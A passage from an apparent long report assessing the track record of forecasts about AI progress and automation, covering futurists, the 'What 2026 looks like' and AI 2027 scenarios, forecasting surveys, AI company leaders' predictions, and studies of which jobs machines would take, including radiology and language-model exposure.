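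Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 mostly failed by being too early. He expected keyboards to be rare, displays built into glasses and contact lenses to be normal, and life expectancy to pass 100. He may do better on AI itself. He has said since 1999 that a machine will pass a convincing Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that it would. In the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, AI researchers' forecast for human-level AI was 2061. By February 2026, users of Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2033, according to a table in *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*. The definitions differ, but Kurzweil's date was decades earlier than the researchers' and is only a few years earlier than the one from Metaculus.

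### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI, partly on the strength of forecasts that looked decades ahead. The case for those grants would be weaker if such forecasts were always worthless, so he had a practical reason to care about old predictions. He paid Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to collect and grade predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

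Excluding predictions that Arb found too ambiguous to grade, Clarke was right about 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. In his 2022 essay on the results, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wrote that Heinlein had done badly, especially given how certain he had sounded. He thought Clarke and Asimov had done respectably for people writing magazine articles with no probabilities and no penalty for being wrong, and that their record doesn't show that a more careful attempt would fail.

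Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He graded a longer list of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, Alvin Toffler and Michio Kaku. He rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, and most of the others did about as badly. He also read Arb's grades and thought many of the "correct" predictions were too vague or too obvious to deserve credit.

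Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they graded different people and Luu was stricter, but they also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether the record proves that long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a score of 47% is enough to show that it doesn't. Luu asked whether anyone should rely on such forecasts, and 47% may be far too low for that. He also thought the few forecasters who did well knew their subjects in detail, and that current long-range AI forecasts look more like the work of those who did badly.

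The percentages can't show whether these forecasters did better, because they don't account for how hard the predictions were. Arb tried to correct for this by rating each prediction's difficulty, but people who already know what happened find it hard to judge how surprising it would have looked in 1960. Kurzweil's scores of 7%, 42% and 86% come from somewhat different sets of predictions, but they vary so much that a single percentage for any futurist means little without the list of predictions and the grading rules.

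### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Newer forecasts about AI are easier to judge, because they cover one subject and their authors tried to be specific. The best known is *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for a workshop while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued up to 2026, each time choosing the most plausible next year he could think of. He didn't expect the whole story to come true, and it was almost certain not to. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.04%, so the fair way to grade a scenario is one claim at a time.

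Jonny Spicer did that for the years 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year described | Entirely right | Partly right or ambiguous | Entirely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's bottom row adds up the last two columns incorrectly.) The share that was entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story depends on the one before. The totals are rough, because Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on the next scenario, though Lifland didn't check them all.

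Nardo (2026) sorted the main claims by subject in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that most of the technical ones held up, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of Kokotajlo's later scenario, adds two events that Kokotajlo placed in the wrong year. The table combines both sources.

| Claim in the 2021 essay | What happened |
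|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then act as agents | Right, and in that order |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | About right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
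| AI assistants are everywhere in 2026 | Right |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI beats people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI propaganda surges | Some did appear, but much less than he feared |
| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Kokotajlo says he was "probably just wrong about this" |
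| The internet splits into separate ideological versions, such as a Christian one | Wrong |

Even on chips and Diplomacy, Kokotajlo foresaw the event, and his only error was dating it too late. But the social events he predicted didn't happen, or happened on a much smaller scale.

Kokotajlo based his technical predictions on curves researchers had published by 2021, which showed how language models improved with more computing power and data. He assumed those curves would continue when many people expected them to flatten. Nobody had a similar curve for propaganda. He reasoned that if AI could write persuasive text cheaply, people would use it to change minds on a large scale. He was right that AI could write such text cheaply, but it didn't follow that people would use it that way.

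Kokotajlo told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the method had worked better than he expected. In his own essay, he had invited anyone who mocked its errors to produce a scenario they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The challenge is fair, because most people writing about AI that year made far less specific predictions, but readers remember this essay partly because its predictions did well.

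### *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to write a sequel. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass people at every task during 2027. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme.

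Readers often assumed the authors thought this would more likely than not happen by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers had been 2030. The authors were partly to blame for the confusion, because the scenario describes the progress of 2027 as "roughly our median guess".

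In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast events had moved compared with the scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so by this simple measure its valuation rose at a third of the predicted pace.

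| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and only coding and research agents catch on | Right |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic reached about $65 billion |
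| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The gap was two months at most |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| By mid-2026 China starts merging its AI companies' research | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against them |

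Overall, the authors put the pace at about 65%. That number depends a lot on how they averaged. They averaged within each subject first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

Their measure of how much AI speeds up research scored especially low. One of the scenario's writers explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their error was therefore mostly in judging AI's effect at the time they wrote the story, rather than in predicting its later progress.

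When AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses. Revenue had also moved further ahead of the scenario's forecast. The largest error was about public opinion. The survey the group had chosen to measure worry about AI showed no increase, and the group wonders whether it should have picked a better measure.

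The scenario's revenue forecast for the leading company was too low for September 2026 by more than 40%, although the revenue forecast had looked like the scenario's weakest point. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called it implausible that OpenAI would earn $140 billion in 2027, when the company itself expected to pass only $125 billion in 2029. The critic was right that the calculation assumed too many paying subscribers in April 2025 (27 million, when the true number was 20 million), but much of the revenue growth came from businesses paying for coding tools, above all Anthropic's.

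In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%, a forecast that would earn a log score of −3.2 or worse.

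During 2025 the same authors had pushed their dates for advanced AI later, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029. By November all of them expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If METR is right, their April 2025 forecasts were closer to the truth than the ones they held after a year of revision. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The events of 2027 will be a much better test than an estimate from inside one company.

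Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in June 2024. His essay *Situational Awareness* called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. The main prediction is still unresolved. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's model Claude grade the rest, so it is hard to know how much to trust the grades.

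### The AI Digest survey

Two successful authors could just be lucky, so it helps to look at a larger group with similar views. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict what would happen in 2025. It recruited the 421 participants mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

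These people had chosen to take part and were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, whereas the conference authors in ESPAI put that date at 2047. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Almost three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, but most of those had five years' experience or less.

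| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

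This is the best set of benchmark forecasts by any group since 2021. The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, somewhat too high once and too low twice. About two-thirds of the forecasters had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. But predicting a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to 40% within a year still required a good sense of the trend. When LEAP's experts later forecast the same benchmark, most expected a much slower rise.

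Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions hadn't looked at the trend and noted only that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for an increase from low to medium for cyberattacks, 65% for the same increase for acting autonomously, and 30% for an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Like the biologists and superforecasters who were asked about the virology test, many of these forecasters doubted that AI would soon give non-experts much help with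 biological weapons.

They did worst on revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms, and the rest is because revenue multiplied by 4.8 instead of 3.4.

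Forecasters overestimated public concern, however. The median forecaster expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6%. *AI 2027* made the same mistake, and the 2021 essay made a similar one when it expected AI to reshape politics. People who spend much of their time thinking about AI seem to overestimate how much other people think about it.

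Three staff members at AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also did well in the survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, out of 413, Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. It lists only staff who agreed to be named, and Lifland, who chose the scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

Survey participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. They did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Because the whole group forecast the benchmarks so well and its median was 2030, AI Futures Project suggests that people who expect human-level AI by then are right, though it calls this inference naive. The similar accuracy of the two subgroups is a reason for caution, since people can agree about next year's FrontierMath score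 and disagree completely about how much it matters.

### What the company leaders said

The leaders of AI companies make more predictions with specific dates than anyone else, usually in interviews and without giving probabilities. In the spring of 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made two of the most quoted of these predictions.

In March Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. When the six months ended in September, the first claim was plainly false across the software industry. Google, one of the most enthusiastic adopters, had put its own share at somewhat more than 30% in April. In October Amodei said that the prediction had come true on many teams at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, though he hadn't limited it that way in March. AI did start writing most of the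 code at the leading AI companies in 2026, so his forecast was perhaps a year early for them and further off for the industry as a whole.

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth, as he had predicted. The earliest date in Amodei's range has passed, but the range runs to 2030 and "could" is not a probability, so events so far can't prove him wrong.

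Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made both kinds of prediction in one speech in April 2025. He said that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and match the best graduate students in mathematics. The mathematics forecast held up, and AI went on to do far more than he predicted. But most programmers still had jobs in April 2026, although their work had changed a great deal.

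Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights. After the mathematical results of 2026, that looks like one of the best short-range forecasts anyone made. In January 2025, he had forecast that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. That forecast was less accurate, because coding agents spread quickly but general-purpose agents didn't.

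Elon Musk's record is much worse. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. His date for artificial general intelligence is now the end of 2026, the earliest listed in the *Situational Awareness* scorecard. Not all leaders keep moving their dates. Since about 2011, years before Google bought the company, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

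In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which is the next important deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* records that this meant systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason through complex tasks for days or even weeks. AI may already meet the first condition in mathematics. Nobody has fixed a test for "most fields", so people will probably still be arguing after the deadline about whether the prediction came true.

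### Were the leaders right after all?

Todd compared the groups over the 18 months to October 2026 and ranked the superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most of those who were too optimistic were company leaders, and they overestimated progress only slightly. He suggests that when a leader says something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months.

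The rule fits Amodei's claim about code if that claim is read as being about AI companies. It generally fits forecasts about capabilities better than forecasts about jobs. Multiplying Amodei's "one to five years" for entry-level work by up to three would give him until 2040 to be right, which is too loose to be a useful forecast. The rule doesn't fit Musk's forecast about taxis, which have already taken more than six times as long as he said.

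Todd also has an obvious reason to like his conclusion, because his March 2025 article argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. To his credit, he publishes his own errors. About half of the rough projections in that article were too slow, and none was clearly too fast. His one forecast that may prove too high is that the leading AI companies will together be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

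The 18 months he studied were also a period of very rapid progress, and leaders who had made the same predictions in 2015 would have been wrong. Their bias toward predicting fast progress suited the period, and they may also have understood it, but the comparison can't show whether their accuracy came from bias or understanding.

Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic whatever they believe. Bold predictions attract investors, customers and staff, and leaders rarely suffer for missing a predicted date. Their optimism is therefore weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to sell. But leaders also see unreleased models and internal results months before outsiders do. Amodei could know in March 2025 how much code the next Claude was writing, and he could help make his forecast true by deciding how Anthropic's engineers worked. Those advantages help leaders predict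 what AI can do and what will happen inside their own companies, but are much less useful for predicting how other employers, such as insurance firms, will treat their junior staff.

Commercial interests don't always lead to forecasts that are too high, either. OpenAI wanted to impress investors when it projected revenue of $125 billion for 2029, but by September 2026 the annualized revenue of its rival Anthropic was already more than half that amount.

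The larger weakness is that nobody has a full list of what the leaders predicted, so critics and admirers can choose the quotations that suit them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which begins with Simon and Newell on chess, collects only claims that have failed or are still open, so it leaves out every prediction that came true. Bordoloi (2025), in *The AI Prophecies*, reviews old remarks by Larry Page, Jeff Bezos, Jensen Huang and others, and concludes that they saw the AI revolution coming decades early but got quite a few things wrong. Both descriptions could be true of the same people. Todd's comparison has a milder version of this problem, because he also chose which statements to count.

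People who fix their list of predictions in advance get more modest results. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them all a year later. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It grades itself and gives no probabilities, but it can't leave out the failures. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives confidence levels for ten predictions of things that AI would *not* do during the year. By August AI had done one of them, playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. That prediction had the lowest confidence level, 80%. No head of a major AI company has published a list like either of these.

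## Were predictions about which jobs machines would take right?

Forecasting which jobs machines will take requires judging which tasks the technology can do and how that will affect the number of people employed. A forecast can be wrong about either. Economists and AI researchers have published such forecasts since the early 2000s, and employment records now make it possible to check several of them.

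### Work that follows rules

Much of the economics of computers and jobs builds on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The three economists called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. For many other tasks, nobody can write down the rules, because people do them without knowing exactly how. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive at solving problems and communicating.

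In their model, the economy's output is

*Q* = (*L*ᵣ + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *L*ₙᵝ

where *L*ᵣ is routine labour, *L*ₙ is non-routine labour, *C* is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model simply adds computers to routine workers, so employers won't pay a routine worker more than a computer would cost for the same work. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls. Pay for non-routine work rises, because each non-routine worker has more routine work to draw on. If β is 0.5 and cheap computers quadruple the supply of routine work, non-routine pay doubles.

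The economists tested the model on American job descriptions and census data from 1960 to 1998. The shifts during the 1960s were small, but routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, mainly in the industries adopting computers fastest. The model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. It fit the past well, but the economists already had the data when they published it, so the fit doesn't count as a successful forecast.

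The model also implied that some work was safe for the time being, a prediction that can be checked. Autor and colleagues gave two examples of non-routine tasks, driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane wrote about a truck driver in traffic, and their example of a left turn across oncoming vehicles became famous. They explained in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005) that the driver combines what he sees and hears with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel. They thought it would be very hard to put that information into a form a computer could use, and they doubted that anyone could work out the driver's rules even then.

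Self-driving vehicles succeeded in a major demonstration in 2005, the year after the book came out, and Waymo's driverless taxis now routinely turn left across traffic. The cheque example was already doubtful when the book was published, because in 1998 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues had described a commercial system that used neural networks to read several million cheques a day.

The economists were right that nobody could write out the rules a driver follows. Engineers instead trained systems on large numbers of examples. Autor and his co-authors knew about neural networks, but mentioned them only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Levy and Murnane even counted patterns learned from data as a kind of rule, but thought such patterns were good enough only for tasks like spotting credit card fraud, not for driving. They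 qualified their claim with "at least today", so they never said that computers would never drive. The economists' mistake was to expect the limits of the software of the time to last longer than they did.

### Where the 47% came from

Ten years later, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to update the list of safe tasks in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They argued that computers could now learn almost any task for which there was enough data, unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks": handling objects in cluttered or irregular places, creative thinking, and social skills such as negotiation and care.

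Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they used these descriptions to label the 70 occupations they felt most sure about, marking each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if they couldn't. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the ratings. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

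Finally, they calculated that occupations with a probability of automation above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment, those below 30% accounted for 33%, and the rest were in between. The famous 47% figure therefore combines computer scientists' judgement of what machines could do with the data economists use to describe jobs.

When Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures only how well the classifier reproduced the researchers' own opinions. If they were too optimistic about self-driving trucks, the classifier would have carried that error over to every occupation with similar ratings.

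The 47% is also easy to misread. It counts every worker in occupations given more than a 70% probability of automation, and no workers in other occupations. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were making no attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and that the jobs were "potentially automatable" over "perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport, logistics and office support, so it's not surprising that many readers took the number as a forecast of job losses. Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, treated it as a 47% fall in jobs over 20 years, which is more than Frey and Osborne claimed.

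Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of vulnerable work. He compared what happened to them between 2008 and 2018 with what the bureau's staff had projected. The table shows a few.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
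| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| All 27 occupations | +8% | +8% |
| All jobs in the economy | +10% | +7% |

As a group, the occupations that writers on automation expected machines to take over grew slightly faster than the rest of the economy. The bureau's projection for the group was almost exactly right, but its projections for individual occupations were often far off, and the errors cancelled out. Programmers and telemarketers did lose jobs on the scale those writers expected. But both occupations had already shrunk by about a third in the previous decade, so Handel doubts that new AI was the cause. Changes in how the government classifies occupations may also have affected some of the numbers.

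The comparison is only a partial test of Frey and Osborne's forecast, because half of the decade was over before they published, and "a decade or two" from 2013 runs to 2033. If their 47% meant lost jobs, employment in the whole economy would have to shrink by more than a quarter in each of two decades. That would be unusual, since only 9% of jobs between 1999 and 2018 were in occupations that shrank that fast.

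Truck driving shows most clearly what went wrong. Frey and Osborne put its chance of automation at 79%. In *RoboTruckers* (2021), the sociologist Karen Levy explains that truckers also keep food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs, deal with customers and paperwork, and sometimes spend hours moving around a yard until a loading bay is free. Highway driving is the easiest part of the job for a machine. Even so, when a self-driving truck delivered 50,000 cans of Budweiser across 120 miles of Colorado, it had a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, two tow trucks and three company vehicles. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had been too pessimistic about whether a computer could drive. Frey and Osborne were right that it could, but they were too quick to conclude that it could do the rest of a trucker's job.

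Frey and Osborne also misjudged some of the technology. They thought creative occupations would be among the last to be automated, and gave mathematicians' development of new principles as an example of work that was hard to automate. In 2026 AI was solving important open problems in mathematics, while robots still struggled to fold laundry. Frey and Osborne were right that dexterity was a bottleneck, but they expected machines to become dexterous before becoming creative.

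### Nine per cent or forty-seven?

The main objection to the 47% estimate was that it treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same job. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at the tasks individual workers did. They estimated that on average only 9% of jobs were automatable in 21 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The figure was 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

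The gap is so large because most jobs include some work that is hard to automate. Suppose bookkeeping has a 75% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method puts every bookkeeper at high risk. Researchers who survey individual bookkeepers may find that most also advise clients or train colleagues, and that only one in ten spends nearly all day on work a computer could do. The second method counts only that tenth as high-risk. According to Hyee, a later OECD estimate that also accounted for differences between workers put 14% of jobs at high risk across countries, and 10% in the United States.

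The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked that later estimate against employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. It used the OECD's own risk scores, so it too is only an indirect test of Frey and Osborne. Employment grew in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others. But employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 18% in the safer half. If the riskier occupations had grown as fast as the safer ones, they would have had about 11% more jobs by 2019.

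The OECD calls its scores good predictors of employment growth, which is fair on average, but there are large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk score, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet they had the second-fastest growth. The averages also give small and large occupations equal weight, and jobs in farming and manufacturing grow slowly for reasons other than automation. The scores gave some idea of which occupations would grow more slowly, but not of how many jobs would be lost, and hardly any occupations shrank during those seven years.

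Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in a new paper ten years after their original study. In the Oxford Martin School's press statement, *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*, they said that AI had widened the range of work computers can do, and that a task may be open to automation if people can do it remotely. They still expected the old bottlenecks to automation to remain without major breakthroughs. They thought that face-to-face relationships would keep their value, and that companies would be slow to use generative AI where mistakes are dangerous, as in driving. They also expected AI to make many jobs easier for less skilled people, so creative professionals might face more competition and lower pay even if they kept their jobs.

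They now thought that AI creates mostly by recombining existing ideas. Frey told Fortune (2023) that it was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". This view fitted the chatbots of 2023 but is hard to reconcile with AI's work in mathematics in 2026, so their reappraisal of what AI could do went out of date even faster than the original.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known prediction about a single profession came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists now. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he added that it might take ten.

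Ten years later, the number of radiologists working in the United States had grown by about 10%, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Other sources give lower figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an average of about $354,000 for May 2023, and another estimate for 2025 was $520,000, still more than 48% higher than in 2015. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

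The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's technical expertise, but the advice depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond, which was outside it.

Hinton's technical prediction was partly right. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But most such models look for one problem in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a normal day's work. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* is more favorable to Hinton, and describes AI in 2026 as matching or exceeding doctors' performance.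 Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis and got the timing wrong.

Even a perfect image reader would not have had the effect he expected on the profession, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. If AI took over all the diagnosis, hospitals could handle the same number of scans with a third fewer radiologists, but they would need as many as before if the number of scans rose by half. Caseloads did rise by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading.

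Hinton's biggest mistake was therefore to assume that a machine that could read scans could do a radiologist's whole job. Training in radiology often takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, they would have run out of new radiologists in the early 2020s, during a shortage. The resident doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows several people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

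Gans and two fellow economists gave a sounder analysis than Hinton's in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They examined what radiologists do all day and listed five roles that would still need a person in the short and medium term, such as deciding which image to take and when to overrule the machine. But they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, and they made no forecast that could have proved wrong.

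Gans also compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Reading scans looked like an ideal task for AI, so he thinks people in other jobs should worry less if even radiologists are thriving. That may be too optimistic, because most occupations don't have a law that reserves the final decision for them, or customers who want a quarter more of what they produce.

### Exposure to language models

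After ChatGPT appeared, forecasters needed new lists of vulnerable jobs. The most widely used came from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, two of her colleagues at OpenAI and an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. Both people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task listed in O\*NET without lowering quality. In the paper's main score, a task counts as 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1 and two score 0.5, has an exposure of 0.5.

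"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks in the occupations of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks for about 19%. Exposure was generally higher in better-paid work. Frey and Osborne's earlier scores had put lower-paid jobs at greater risk. In 2016, President Obama's economic advisers used those scores to estimate that jobs paying less than $20 an hour had an 83% chance of automation, compared with 4% for jobs paying more than $40.

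Eloundou and her colleagues were careful not to predict job losses. Their score measures time saved, which an employer can use to cut staff or to get more done. The time savings are also uncertain, because programming scores very high but the experienced programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the score may have been right but too early.

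The strongest evidence that exposure matters for employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

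A company in trouble may hire fewer people in every occupation, so the economists also compared occupations within the same company at the same time. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell by about 13% relative to those in the least exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, with no such decline where they mostly used it to learn or improve their own work. A single exposure score can't separate these two uses, which is a serious weakness if they have opposite effects on hiring.

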